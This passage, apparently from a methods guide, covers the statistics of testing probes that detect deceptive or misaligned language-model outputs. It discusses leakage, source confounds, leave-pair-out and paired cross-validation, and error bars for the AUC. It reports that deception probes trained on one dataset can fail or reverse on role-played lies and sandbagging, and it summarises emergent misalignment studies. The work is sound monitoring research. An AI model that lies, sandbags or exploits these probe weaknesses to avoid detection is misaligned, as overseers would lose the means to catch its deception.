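Permutation tests should also shuffle the labels of whole clusters. In the example with copied transcripts, shuffling labels one transcript at a time would give many copies a different label from their original. This would remove much of the leak from the shuffled runs but leave it in the real result, which would then look highly significant. With five deceptive and five honest templates, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004, however many transcripts the templates produce.

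### Differences that every fold shares

Grouped folds do not help when the classes differ in the same way throughout the dataset. Suppose the prompt used to generate deceptive transcripts requires a cover story, which makes them longer than the honest ones. A probe that only measures length will do well in every fold. The same can happen with topic, style or the model that wrote the text. Cross-validation cannot reveal this problem because the difference is present in both the training and test examples.

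In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect with probes for malicious prompts. The 18 datasets contained 105,000 prompts, including attacks, harmful requests and ordinary emails. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17. Six of these were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so for these 11 a probe could get the label right by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations 89% of the time.

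Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out. On the other three models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

Some of the drop may come from combining scores from 17 separately trained probes in one AUC. But accuracy, which Fomin measured separately for each dataset, also fell. On a dataset with equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts, accuracy was 94.5% on held-out prompts when the probe was trained on other prompts from the same source, and 69.1% when that source was left out of training. On another dataset, accuracy fell only 1.2 points, so a cross-validated result can't be used to predict how large the drop will be on any particular source. Fomin also tried seven methods for reducing a classifier's dependence on its sources,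 and none eliminated the drop.

A shortage of prompts doesn't explain the gap between the cross-validated AUC of 0.996 and the AUC of 0.912. The DeLong interval for 0.912 was already narrow, at 0.911 to 0.915. More prompts from the same datasets would have narrowed it further without reducing the gap.

A small pool adds accidental differences between the classes to those that come from how the data were made. An irrelevant trait, like a useless score, is more likely to match the labels by chance when there are few examples. If the trait varies only between templates, that chance depends on the number of templates. With five deceptive and five honest templates, about one unrelated trait in 126 will separate the classes perfectly. A language model's activations reflect many traits, so a few will probably separate the classes this way. More templates would remove these accidental matches, but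 not a difference in how the two classes were generated.

Researchers can balance a dataset for the traits they know about. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, used equal numbers of examples with each label in their training data and controlled for length and the number of messages. Traits nobody thought of remain a problem, and finding them requires testing on data produced in another way.

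### A pressure test of deception probes

Kumar ran such tests on probes trained to detect false answers to factual questions. On clean test data, their AUCs were at least 0.998 for all four sizes of Gemma 3. Kumar then added one of eight style instructions to the prompts, such as to answer like a pirate or in a flat, robotic monotone, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers for each style. Kumar also tried the probes on two other deception datasets, one of role-played lies and one where the model contradicts its own beliefs.

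| Model size (parameters) | Clean data | Average over eight styles | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.572 | 0.217 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.443 | 0.753 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.460 | 0.147 |

The results on clean data did not predict these failures or which model they would affect most. The probe with the highest AUC on clean data performed worst when the style changed. Kumar suggests that larger models follow the style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the superficial cues that the probe had learned.

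Probes sometimes transferred fairly well between datasets. On the four-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on role-play had AUCs of 0.874 and 0.854 on the other two datasets. For the two largest models, Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the target dataset, but the average AUC did not improve, so using the wrong layer does not alone explain the transfer failures.

Training on more varied data helped the probes handle unseen styles. Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUC was 0.979 for the four-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest one. The new experiment also used a different layer of the largest model, which seems to explain most of the increase from the earlier 0.485. At that layer, a probe trained only on clean data already averaged 0.921 on the same four unseen styles,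 so the added styles improved the AUC by about 0.06.

A team with only clean data would have had no good way to choose that layer, because the AUC on clean data was above 0.996 at every layer past the first 30% of each model's layers. The prompts in every style also contained the instruction to be honest or to lie, so the improved probes may still be detecting that instruction.

### When the ranking reverses

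An AUC of 0.147 means the ranking is largely reversed. The same reversal appeared in other models in a transfer test from August 2026. The test used three datasets from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, covering role-played lies, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). For each of five open models with one to nine billion parameters, the researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two.

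On held-out examples from the same dataset, each model's average AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 transfers to a different dataset, the average was 0.468, and 11 were below 0.5. The probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

The sandbagging set had 420 deceptive and 512 honest dialogues, and the standard errors of these five AUCs were at most 0.016, too small for sampling error to explain the reversal. The difference in format may have caused it, since the role-play dialogues were free-form text and the sandbagging answers were multiple-choice, but the test didn't establish this. The test also ran small models on text that a 70-billion-parameter model had written, so the original probes for the larger model might transfer better.

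A modest number of labelled examples from a new source can reveal a failure this large, though another thousand role-play dialogues would not have revealed it. With 20 independent examples per class, an AUC of 0.2 would be well below what chance is likely to produce.

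## How the number of folds changes bias and variance

A team that cross-validates a probe has to choose the number of folds and how to combine the held-out scores. These choices matter more for the AUC than for accuracy, which is calculated by checking each example separately. The AUC is calculated by comparing the scores of pairs of examples, and in cross-validation the two scores may come from different models.

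### Scores from different models

Leave-one-out cross-validation has to use the pooled AUC, because each fold contains only one example and AUC compares pairs. The two scores in each pair then come from different models.

Suppose a team has 20 deceptive and 20 honest transcripts, and the activations carry no information about deception. A sensible classifier would ignore the activations and give every transcript the same score, namely the share of deceptive transcripts in its training set. Leave-one-out then produces these scores:

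| Transcript left out | Deceptive ones in training | Honest ones in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 19 | 20 | 19/39 = 0.487 |
| Honest | 20 | 19 | 20/39 = 0.513 |

Every honest transcript gets a higher score than every deceptive one, so all 400 pairs are in the wrong order and the pooled AUC is 0. But each of the 40 models gives every transcript the same score, so its true AUC is 0.5.

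*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) calls this effect distributional bias. Leaving out an example always shifts the average training label away from that example's own label. The bias can also inflate the AUC. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues, 2018) describes a useless rule that scores every example as 1/(positives in training) − 1/(negatives in training). With 20 examples per class, every left-out positive scores 1/19 − 1/20 and every left-out negative scores 1/20 − 1/19, so all positives rank above all negatives and the pooled AUC is 1.

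The intercept of a logistic regression follows the training class balance in the same way. When there is no signal, leaving out a deceptive transcript lowers the intercept by about 0.05 on the logit scale, and leaving out an honest one raises it by the same amount. The size of the resulting bias depends on how widely the scores vary for other reasons. If they have a standard deviation of 1, the pooled AUC of a useless probe averages about 0.47. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, it averages about 0.23. A heavy penalty on large weights makes the bias worse because it reduces the variation in scores but usually doesn't shrink the intercept.

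The same problem can occur with larger folds. If a team splits 15 positives and 15 negatives into ten folds without regard to class, one fold may get three positives. The model tested on that fold then trains on 12 positives and 15 negatives, and gives those three positives unusually low scores. Stratification, which keeps the class proportions as equal as possible across folds, prevents most of this, but some imbalance remains here because a fold of three examples can't be half positive.

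### How large the bias can be

Medical researchers met this problem in gene-expression studies, which have few patients, thousands of measurements and often weak signals. Parker, Günter and Bedo measured it with simulations in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (2007). In the simplest simulation, they drew 30 examples from a single bell curve, labelled between 10% and 90% of them positive, and ran ten-fold cross-validation with a classifier that used both the measurements and the class proportions in its training set. They repeated this 500 times.

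The within-fold AUC averaged 0.5 at every class proportion, as it should for data without a signal. The pooled AUC was well below 0.5, especially for unbalanced classes. In some simulations on random data, it was below 0.3. Stratified folds removed much, but not all, of the bias.

The bias shrank as the signal grew stronger. When the signal was so weak that the best possible AUC was about 0.64, the bias was still statistically significant in pools of up to 60 examples. It could also change which classifier looked best. In one comparison with 50 examples, one support vector machine scored higher than another under ordinary cross-validation over a range of class proportions, but it scored lower once Parker and colleagues removed the bias.

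The same pattern appeared in data from 98 breast cancer patients, 52 of whom developed distant metastases within five years. Shuffling the labels should have given an AUC of 0.5, but with 50 patients, the pooled AUC of a support vector machine with curved boundaries fell short by more than its standard error of 0.08. A linear support vector machine, which is closer to a probe, was affected much less. On the real labels, its bias with 50 patients was well below the standard error.

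A linear probe on thousands of activation values may therefore have less of this bias than small medical models do. Montoya Perez and colleagues found support for this in simulations where they trained ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, on 30 examples without any signal. Leave-one-out had a marked negative bias with ten inputs but none with 1,000. A probe with a much heavier penalty could still be affected, so it would be unwise to rely on a large number of inputs to remove the bias.

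Parker and colleagues recommend the within-fold AUC, which never compares scores from different models. For measures that need pooled scores, they propose balanced cross-validation, which deletes at most one random example of each class from each training set so that all training sets have the same class counts. In leave-one-out, it deletes one example of the class opposite to the one left out. Every model in the example above would then train on 19 deceptive and 19 honest transcripts, and the AUC would return to 0.5.

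Pooled scores are not fully comparable even when the class counts are equal, because each model learns slightly different weights from its own training set and one may give generally higher scores than another. These differences are random, so they pull the pooled AUC towards 0.5 rather than towards 0. With five folds and 20 examples per class, only 80 of the 400 pairs have two scores from the same model, and the other 320 contain some of this noise. On the full breast cancer data, the within-fold AUC was slightly higher than the pooled AUC for this reason, even with balanced folds.

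A similar problem could arise if the positives come in several kinds. Parker and colleagues point out that unrecognised subclasses may be unevenly spread over the folds even when the two main classes are evenly spread. For example, if most of the transcripts about hidden errors land in one fold, the model that scores them will have been trained on few others like them.

### Leave-pair-out

The within-fold AUC has its own weakness in small pools, because it ignores every pair whose members are in different folds. Leave-pair-out avoids both problems:

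1. Hold out one positive and one negative.
2. Train a model on all the other examples.
3. Score the two held-out examples with that model, and record whether the positive scores higher, counting a tie as half.
4. Repeat for every possible pair of one positive and one negative.
5. Average the results.

Leave-pair-out cross-validation on 20 deceptive and 20 honest transcripts takes 400 models, each trained on 19 transcripts of each class. The same model scores both transcripts in a pair, and every training set has the same class balance. The splits aren't random, so two teams with the same transcripts and settings will get the same AUC.

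In *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques*, Airola, Pahikkala and colleagues (2011) ran an extensive simulation study comparing leave-pair-out with the standard methods for estimating the AUC of the particular classifier that a researcher would train on the whole pool. Many standard methods had a large bias or a large variance. Leave-pair-out was almost unbiased, and its error varied as little as that of the best alternatives. An earlier workshop paper, *A comparison of AUC estimators in small-sample studies* (2009), had reached a similar conclusion for small biological datasets. According to Montoya Perez and colleagues, the 2011 study also found that averaging over folds gave a high variance when the pool was small. So the within-fold AUC that Parker and colleagues recommend solves the bias problem but loses some precision.

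Medical statisticians independently arrived at the same method by modifying cross-validation to leave out one case and one control at a time. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* reports that they discovered only later that machine-learning researchers had already named it.

Montoya Perez and colleagues tested leave-pair-out on pools of 30 examples, with between 10% and 50% positives, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. When the data had no signal, leave-pair-out's average error was close to zero for both ridge regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier. When there was a signal, it slightly underestimated the AUC, because its training sets are two examples smaller than the full pool. They also drew 617 samples of 30 points from prostate scans and used the rest of the roughly 86,000 points to determine the true AUC. Leave-one-out with ridge regression gave estimates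 that were far too low on average, while leave-pair-out was almost unbiased except when the classes were very unbalanced.

Leave-pair-out estimates were still imprecise in small pools. With only three positives among the 30 examples, estimates from every method varied more than in balanced pools. In the more balanced simulations without a signal, leave-one-out and leave-pair-out had about the same variance. Leave-pair-out therefore helps mainly by reducing bias compared with leave-one-out, and by using pairs that the within-fold AUC leaves out.

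Leave-pair-out gives an AUC but no ROC curve, because an example gets a different score in each of its pairs. Tournament leave-pair-out, introduced by Montoya Perez and colleagues, gives both. It holds out every possible pair in turn, including two positives or two negatives, and treats each comparison as a match that the higher score wins. Each example's final score is its number of wins, and ranking the examples by this score gives a full ROC curve. A pool of 40 transcripts requires 780 models, and each transcript is in 39 matches.

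Because a different model scores each match, the results can form a cycle in which transcript A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Cycles are common when small changes in the training data change the model a lot. They were rare with ridge regression, for which the tournament AUC was about the same as the ordinary leave-pair-out AUC. They were more frequent with the nearest-neighbour classifier, for which the tournament AUC was slightly too low on simulated data. Montoya Perez and colleagues advise checking that the two AUCs agree before using the curve.

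### More training data but fewer pairs

With ordinary stratified folds, increasing the number of folds, K, leaves more examples for training, which brings each model closer to the one the developer will train on the whole pool. But it also makes each test set smaller, so the within-fold AUC is computed from fewer pairs.

To see the first effect, suppose the activations have 100 independent dimensions with normally distributed noise, and the two classes' averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart. A probe scores each example by its position along the line through the two class averages in its training set. Trained on 20 examples per class, it has an expected AUC of about 0.86. With two folds, it trains on ten per class and its expected AUC is about 0.80, so cross-validation underestimates the AUC by about 0.06. With five folds, the underestimate is about 0.02.

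The second effect follows from the number of pairs compared. Each of the K folds contains n₁/K positives and n₀/K negatives, which make n₁n₀/K² positive-negative pairs, so there are n₁n₀/K pairs across all K folds.

| Method, 20 examples per class | Training examples per class | Shortfall in the AUC | Pairs compared | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 folds | 10 | 0.06 | 200 | 0.052 |
| 5 folds | 16 | 0.02 | 80 | 0.055 |
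| 10 folds | 18 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.059 |
| 20 folds | 19 | Less than 0.01 | 20 | 0.067 |
| Leave-pair-out | 19 | Less than 0.01 | 400 | 0.051 |

The standard errors in the last column are for a fixed classifier with an AUC of 0.9 and exponential scores, so they isolate the effect of the unused pairs. Retraining the probe for each fold would add further variation. For five folds, the calculation goes like this:

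1. Each fold has four positives and four negatives. The numerator of the covariance formula is 0.09 + 3 × 0.0082 + 3 × 0.0426 = 0.242.
2. Dividing by the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs gives a variance of 0.0152 for the AUC of one fold.
3. The five folds share no examples, so the variance of their average is 0.0152/5 = 0.00303.
4. The square root is 0.055.

With ten folds, each fold has two examples per class, and the same steps give a standard error of 0.059. With 20 folds, each fold has one positive and one negative, and its AUC has a variance of 0.09, so the standard error is √(0.09/20) = 0.067. Using 20 folds is the same as matching each positive with one random negative, as in the lower bound for a perfect result.

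Rearranging the formula shows where the loss comes from:

Variance = (Q₂ − A²)/n₁ + (Q₁ − A²)/n₀ + K × R/(n₁ × n₀)

R = A(1 − A) − (Q₁ − A²) − (Q₂ − A²)

The first two terms come from the earlier approximation and don't depend on K. R is the part of a comparison's variance that comes from the particular combination of two examples. The third term divides R by the number of pairs used, n₁n₀/K, so it grows in proportion to K. At an AUC of 0.9, R is about 0.039.

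The third term becomes unimportant in larger pools because its denominator is the product of the class sizes. With 20 examples per class, using ten folds gives a standard error 15% larger than using all the pairs. With 100 per class, it is only 3% larger.

Among the ordinary K-fold designs in the table, the two-fold design trains the probe on too little data, and the 20-fold design leaves too many pairs unused. Five and ten folds are both reasonable, and the better choice depends on how quickly the probe still improves with more examples.

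### Sampling variance and split noise

A real cross-validated AUC also varies because each fold trains a new model. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) derives an exact formula for the total variance, starting from the two ways each example affects the result. An example contributes its own score when it is in the test fold, and it changes the model that scores other examples when it is in a training set.

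The total variance of the AUC estimate has two parts. Sampling variance comes from which examples the researchers happened to collect. It is the variance that would remain if they averaged over every possible way of assigning the examples to folds. Split noise comes from the particular assignment they used.

For a large pool of n examples, the leading part of the variance is:

Variance ≈ (V + T + 2C)/n

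V is the variance of an example's effect through its own evaluation, T is the variance of its effect through training, and C is the covariance between the two effects. A fixed classifier has only V. C can be negative, so retraining can make the total variance larger or smaller than V/n.

The training sets overlap more as K increases, but K does not appear in this formula because K-fold cross-validation gives every example the same average weight in training and testing, whatever K is. In a pool of 40, each example is in the test fold exactly once, so its weight as a test example is 1/40. With five folds, it is in four of the five training sets and makes up 1/32 of each, so its average weight in training is 4/5 × 1/32 = 1/40. With ten folds, it is in nine of the ten training sets and makes up 1/36 of each, which also gives 9/10 × 1/36 = 1/40.

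For measures computed on each example separately, such as squared error, O'Connell and Speiser conclude that leave-one-out usually has the smallest variance of any K-fold design. It has no split noise, because there is only one way to leave out each example once. Many people believe its variance is high because its training sets are almost identical, which makes the models' errors strongly correlated, so averaging does not cancel them. O'Connell and Speiser consider this misleading because, although the errors are correlated, the correlations add up to the same amount for every K in the leading part of the variance.

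The conclusion assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source, and that the order of the training examples does not affect the fitted model. It also assumes that combinations of several examples contribute little to the variance compared with the examples' separate effects. Each model must depend only on its own training set, so the penalty can be chosen by an inner cross-validation on that set but not fixed as a multiple of the whole pool's size. For leave-one-out to have the smallest variance, the sampling variance also must not increase with the size of the training set. O'Connell and Speiser expect this of ordinary learning methods but give examples where it fails.

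The condition on combinations is doubtful for a probe with 8,192 weights and 40 examples. Such a probe can fit any labelling of its training data, so the effect of one transcript may depend heavily on which others are present. The leading part of the variance may then be a poor approximation of the total. The theory refutes the general argument from overlapping training sets, but it doesn't prove that K is unimportant in a pool this small.

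### Why the AUC is different

Leave-one-out can't be the best choice for the within-fold AUC because each fold holds only one example, which leaves no positive-negative pair to compare. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation has an extra source of split noise for this AUC, because each random split puts a different 1/K of the pairs in the same fold, and the result depends partly on which pairs those are.

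O'Connell and Speiser find that, in large pools, this adds (K − 1) × R/(n₁ × n₀) to the variance. The formula for a fixed classifier gives the same increase over the variance with all the pairs. The increase is larger when one class is scarce. A pool of four positives and 36 negatives has 144 pairs, while a pool with 20 of each has 400, so the increase is about 2.8 times as large for the same R.

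An intermediate number of folds can be best for the AUC, because increasing K improves training but also adds variance from unused pairs and random splits. Leave-pair-out uses every pair and has no split noise, so it is the AUC counterpart of leave-one-out. It has the smallest variance whenever its larger training sets do not increase the leading term of the sampling variance.

O'Connell and Speiser checked their formulas with simulations of 250, 500 and 1,000 examples. Each example had two inputs, and the classifier predicted its label from a weighted average of its neighbours' labels. They tested two, five and ten folds, along with other designs, and estimated each total variance from 100,000 simulated datasets. Once the formulas included the effects of pairs of examples, the measured variances ranged from 0.8% below to 6% above predicted.

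With 250 examples, the variance for squared error fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out. For the AUC, the variance was lower with five folds than with ten at all three sample sizes. The advantage was probably small. For a fixed classifier with an AUC of 0.9 and 125 examples in each class, going from ten folds to five reduces the standard error by only about 1.5%. The simulation had at least 250 examples and only two inputs, so it is better evidence for the theory than for any specific number of folds for a probe trained on 40 transcripts.

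### Paired K-fold

Paired K-fold cross-validation, which Yousef proposed in 2019, uses every pair without requiring as many models as leave-pair-out. It deals the two classes into folds separately and then combines them in every possible way. For 20 deceptive and 20 honest transcripts and K = 5, the procedure is:

1. Deal the deceptive transcripts into five folds of four, and do the same with the honest ones.
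2. Hold out one deceptive fold and one honest fold, and train a probe on the remaining 16 deceptive and 16 honest transcripts.
3. Compute the AUC on the 4 × 4 = 16 held-out pairs.
4. Repeat for all 25 combinations of a deceptive fold and an honest fold, and average the 25 AUCs.

The 25 combinations cover 25 × 16 = 400 pairs, so each pair counts exactly once. The training sets are the same size as in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, so the pessimistic bias is the same. In O'Connell and Speiser's theory, paired K-fold removes the noise from unused pairs without changing the sampling variance, so its variance is never larger than that of ordinary stratified K-fold with the same K and number of repetitions.

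A fairer comparison is between paired K-fold and five repetitions of ordinary five-fold cross-validation, since both train 25 models. For a fixed classifier with an AUC of 0.9, the standard error would be 0.051 with paired K-fold and 0.052 with the repetitions. The difference is negligible, so a team whose software lacks the paired method loses little precision by repeating ordinary five-fold cross-validation.

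With K = 20, paired K-fold becomes leave-pair-out and needs 400 models. Section for Clinical Biometrics' *Leave-one-out crossvalidation favors inaccurate estimators* notes that the number of models is the product of the two class sizes, so the computation grows quickly. With 40 stored activation vectors, fitting a logistic regression 400 times is still easy. But if each fit includes an inner five-fold cross-validation over 20 layers and ten penalty strengths, leave-pair-out takes about 400,000 fits, and repeating it for 200 label shuffles takes about 80 million. Paired five-fold cross-validation needs one sixteenth as many.

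In a pool with related examples, both methods should hold out whole clusters, as grouped folds do.

### What repeating the splits can do

Researchers often repeat K-fold cross-validation with different random deals and average the results. O'Connell and Speiser show exactly what this achieves:

Variance after r repetitions = sampling variance + (split noise of one deal)/r

Repeating cross-validation with new random folds reduces only the variance that comes from how the transcripts are split. The sampling variance stays the same because every repetition uses the same transcripts. The table gives the standard errors for a fixed classifier with an AUC of 0.9 and 20 examples per class.

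| Folds | One deal | Ten deals | Unlimited deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.051 |

Ten repetitions recover most of the information in the unused pairs. Further repetitions hardly help, and only new transcripts can reduce the standard error much below 0.051. With retrained probes, the split noise also includes differences between the trained models, so repetition may help more than the table shows.

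Parker and colleagues found in simulations that repeating ten-fold cross-validation ten times reduced the standard deviation of the AUC only moderately, because most of the variation came from differences between datasets. Repetition also does not remove the pessimistic bias, because each model still trains on the same number of examples.

Repeated deals can give similar AUCs even when their average is an imprecise estimate. In the five-fold example, the AUCs would have a standard deviation of about 0.02 for a typical pool, but their average would still have a standard error of at least 0.051. The variation between deals measures only the effect of how the transcripts are dealt into folds, not how much the result would change with a different set of 40 transcripts.

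Because the AUC varies with the random split, researchers can also pick a lucky result. If the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.02 across splits, a team that tries ten random seeds and reports the best result will overstate the AUC by about 0.03 on average. The team should report the average over all the splits, or choose one seed before seeing any results.

### Five examples per class in each fold

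Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) set a minimum number of examples per fold in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model trained on narrowly harmful data starts to behave badly in unrelated situations too. The researchers trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, including insecure code and bad medical advice, and asked each version 350 questions. Another model rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and the researchers counted answers rated 3 or higher as harmful.

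They then trained logistic regressions on the activations at different layers to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. They used stratified five-fold cross-validation and reported the within-fold AUC, leaving out any layer with fewer than five examples of either class in a fold. The AUCs were between 0.75 and 0.95 and were highest around layers 32 to 48.

With five folds, this rule requires at least 25 examples of each class. A fold that only just meets it has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, so its AUC can change only in steps of 0.04, or half that if there are ties. If the true AUC is 0.9, the standard error of that fold's AUC is:

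√[(0.09 + 4 × 0.0082 + 4 × 0.0426)/25] = 0.108

A fold with only 25 positive-negative pairs could easily have an AUC of 0.8 or 1.0, and even a probe that guesses at random would reach 0.84 in about one fold in 20. A single fold's AUC is therefore almost worthless as a measure of performance. The average of five such AUCs has a standard error of about 0.048 for a fixed classifier.

The folds in this study were larger than that. If the probes used one answer to each of the 350 questions, every fold had about 70 answers, so a fold with five harmful answers had about 65 harmless ones. That makes 325 pairs of harmful and harmless answers, compared with 25 when there are five of each. But the standard error at an AUC of 0.9 falls only from 0.108 to 0.094, because there are still only five harmful answers.

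The rule is well justified as a limit on the number of folds. With five examples per class in each fold, the unused pairs increase the standard error by at most about 8% for AUCs between 0.5 and 0.95. With two per fold, the increase can be 18% at an AUC of 0.9, and with one it can be 33%. Under the rule, a team with 20 examples per class could use up to four folds, and a team with 50 could use up to ten. Paired K-fold and leave-pair-out don't need the rule, because they use all the pairs even when the folds are very small.

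Requiring at least five examples per fold is too lenient a test of whether a pool is large enough. A layer with 25 harmful and 25 harmless answers would pass, but a measured AUC of 0.85 there would be less than two standard errors from both 0.75 and 0.95, the ends of the range that Weckauff and colleagues reported.

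## Error bars for a cross-validated AUC

Researchers often report a cross-validated AUC as the mean plus or minus the standard deviation of the fold AUCs, for example 0.90 ± 0.12. The 0.12 measures how much the AUC varies from one small fold to the next, which depends heavily on the number of folds. Many readers will mistake it for a margin of error on the 0.90.

### What the spread across folds measures

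Suppose a fixed classifier has a true AUC of 0.9 with exponential scores, and the pool has 20 examples per class. The covariance formula gives the expected spread.

| Folds | Examples per class in each fold | Standard deviation of the fold AUCs | Standard error of their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.059 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.067 |

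Going from two folds to 20 makes the standard deviation of the fold AUCs four times as large, but the mean only slightly less precise. A difference between two papers' ± figures may therefore mostly reflect the sizes of their folds. Oladri and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.608 ± 0.080, where the 0.080 is probably a standard deviation across folds. With about 25 examples of one class and 15 of the other in each fold, a fixed classifier's fold AUCs would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, while the standard error for all 200 runs would be about 0.04.

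Dividing the standard deviation by √K gives a standard error for the mean, provided the fold results are independent. They are independent for a fixed classifier, because the folds share no examples. But a few folds give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If fold AUCs are normally distributed, 95% of the standard errors estimated from five folds would lie between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true value. An interval of 1.96 estimated standard errors either side of the mean would contain the true AUC only 81% of the time with three folds, 88% with five and 92% with ten. Student's t distribution corrects for this by replacing 1.96 with 4.30, 2.78 and 2.26, respectively.

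*Validating the Validation* (Robinson, Glen and Lee, 2019) re-examined a drug discovery comparison of machine-learning methods on more than 1,300 assays, which are laboratory tests of whether a compound is active. One assay had 90 active and 10 inactive compounds split across three folds, and one fold contained a single inactive compound. A neural network had AUCs of 0.44, 0.62 and 0.64 in the three folds, and a support vector machine had 0.38, 0.97 and 0.68. The standard errors calculated from these values were 0.05 for the network and 0.14 for the support vector machine.

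The Hanley–McNeil formula, applied to folds of these sizes, gives about 0.12 for the network and 0.10 for the support vector machine. The network's three AUCs happened to be similar, which made its average look more than twice as precise as it was. The published figures also seem to divide by three where the usual sample variance divides by two, and correcting this would raise them to 0.06 and 0.17. Robinson and colleagues call the calculation slightly dangerous because it discards what they know about the uncertainty within each fold. In the first fold, the network's interval ran from 0.035 to 0.94.

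In a much larger assay, the AUC varied more across folds than the fold sizes would explain. Each fold's interval for the network was about ±0.006, which implies a standard error of about 0.002 for the average, but the standard error calculated from the spread of the fold AUCs was 0.005. The folds contained compounds with different molecular scaffolds, so some folds were probably harder for the network than others. A wide spread between large folds can therefore be a sign that performance depends on the source of the examples.

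### Why a single run cannot reveal its own variance

A t distribution cannot correct for the training data that the retrained probes share. With 40 transcripts and five folds, each probe trains on 32 transcripts and shares 24 of them with any other probe. If the pool happens to contain very instructive examples, all five probes will be better than usual and all five fold AUCs will be too high. Their spread will be no larger, so the error bar will not reflect this shift.

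In 2004 Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula using the results of one K-fold run can give an unbiased estimate of its variance for every possible distribution of the data. Yousef (2019), in *Estimating the Standard Error of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators of Classification Rules Performance*, explains the covariances behind this result, using the error rate because it is simpler than the AUC. With n examples and m in each fold:

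Variance = [σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ] ÷ n

Each held-out example has a result of 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if not. The variance of one result is σ², the covariance between two results in the same fold is ω, and the covariance between two results in different folds is γ.

To estimate these quantities, a researcher can average the squared results, the products of two results from the same fold, and the products of two results from different folds. If μ is the true error rate, the expected values of these averages are σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², which gives three equations with four unknowns. The square of the observed error rate can't stand in for μ², because its expected value is μ² plus the variance the researcher wants to find. The AUC has more kinds of covariance, since it compares pairs, but a researcher with one run still can't tell whether a high AUC reflects a high true value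 or a lucky pool of examples.

Yousef shows that the usual calculation, which divides the variance of the fold results by K, is too small by γ on average. Even a small γ can matter. With 40 examples, five folds and an error rate of 20%, σ² is 0.16. If ω and γ are both 0.004, a correlation of only 0.025, the true variance is 0.0079, but the fold calculation gives 0.0039 on average. The standard error is then about 0.06 instead of 0.09.

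Random splits without fixed folds have a similar problem. If a team makes 100 random 80/20 splits, dividing the standard deviation of the 100 AUCs by √100 gives a standard error that is far too small, because every split reuses the same pool of examples. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003 that multiplies the standard deviation by √(1/S + t), where S is the number of splits and t is the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. Here the multiplier is √(0.01 + 0.25) = 0.51 instead of 0.1, so the error bar becomes about five times as wide. O'Connell and Speiser show that the correction is right, to a first approximation, only if the correlation between the results of two splits equals the share of examples in the test set. Otherwise the correction can be too large or too small.

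The theorem rules out only a formula that is unbiased for all data. Researchers can still get a useful interval by treating the trained models as fixed, making assumptions about how they respond to new data, or resampling the pool and retraining.

### Which AUC the interval should contain

An interval can be for the average AUC of the K probes trained in this run, the AUC of the final probe trained on the whole pool, or the average AUC the training procedure would achieve over many pools of the same size. The choice matters most when pools are small, because two small pools may produce quite different probes.

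Cross-validation can be uninformative about the final model. In *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 datasets of 90 examples each and fitted a linear regression with ten inputs to each dataset. The cross-validated prediction error was a good estimate of the average error over datasets, but it was almost independent of the fitted model's true error, so it did not indicate whether a particular model was better or worse than average. With 1,000 inputs and a method that selects among them, the correlation between cross-validated and true error was 0.40.

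*Assessment of multiple-biomarker classifiers* (Yousef, 2019) argues that researchers should estimate a classifier's average performance over training sets. The paper is about medical tests that combine many measurements, such as the activity of thousands of genes. Developers of these tests sometimes describe their classifier as frozen and count only the uncertainty from the test cases. Yousef replies that they usually collect more data later and retrain, after which performance can move well outside the original interval.

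The same is true of probes that a team expects to retrain for each new language model. But a company about to deploy one particular probe needs to know that probe's AUC, and cross-validation on a small pool estimates it poorly.

### Treating the trained models as fixed

DeLong's method needs only the held-out scores, the labels and a record of each example's fold. The researcher computes the variance in each fold, adds the variances and divides the sum by K², where K is the number of folds. Applying the method to the pooled scores instead would mix scores from different models.

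LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan published a calculation for the cross-validated AUC in 2015 that is almost identical to DeLong's method. It computes the same shares of correctly ordered pairs within each fold and subtracts the fold's AUC from each share. The variance is the sum of the squared differences for the positives divided by n₁², plus the corresponding sum for the negatives divided by n₀².

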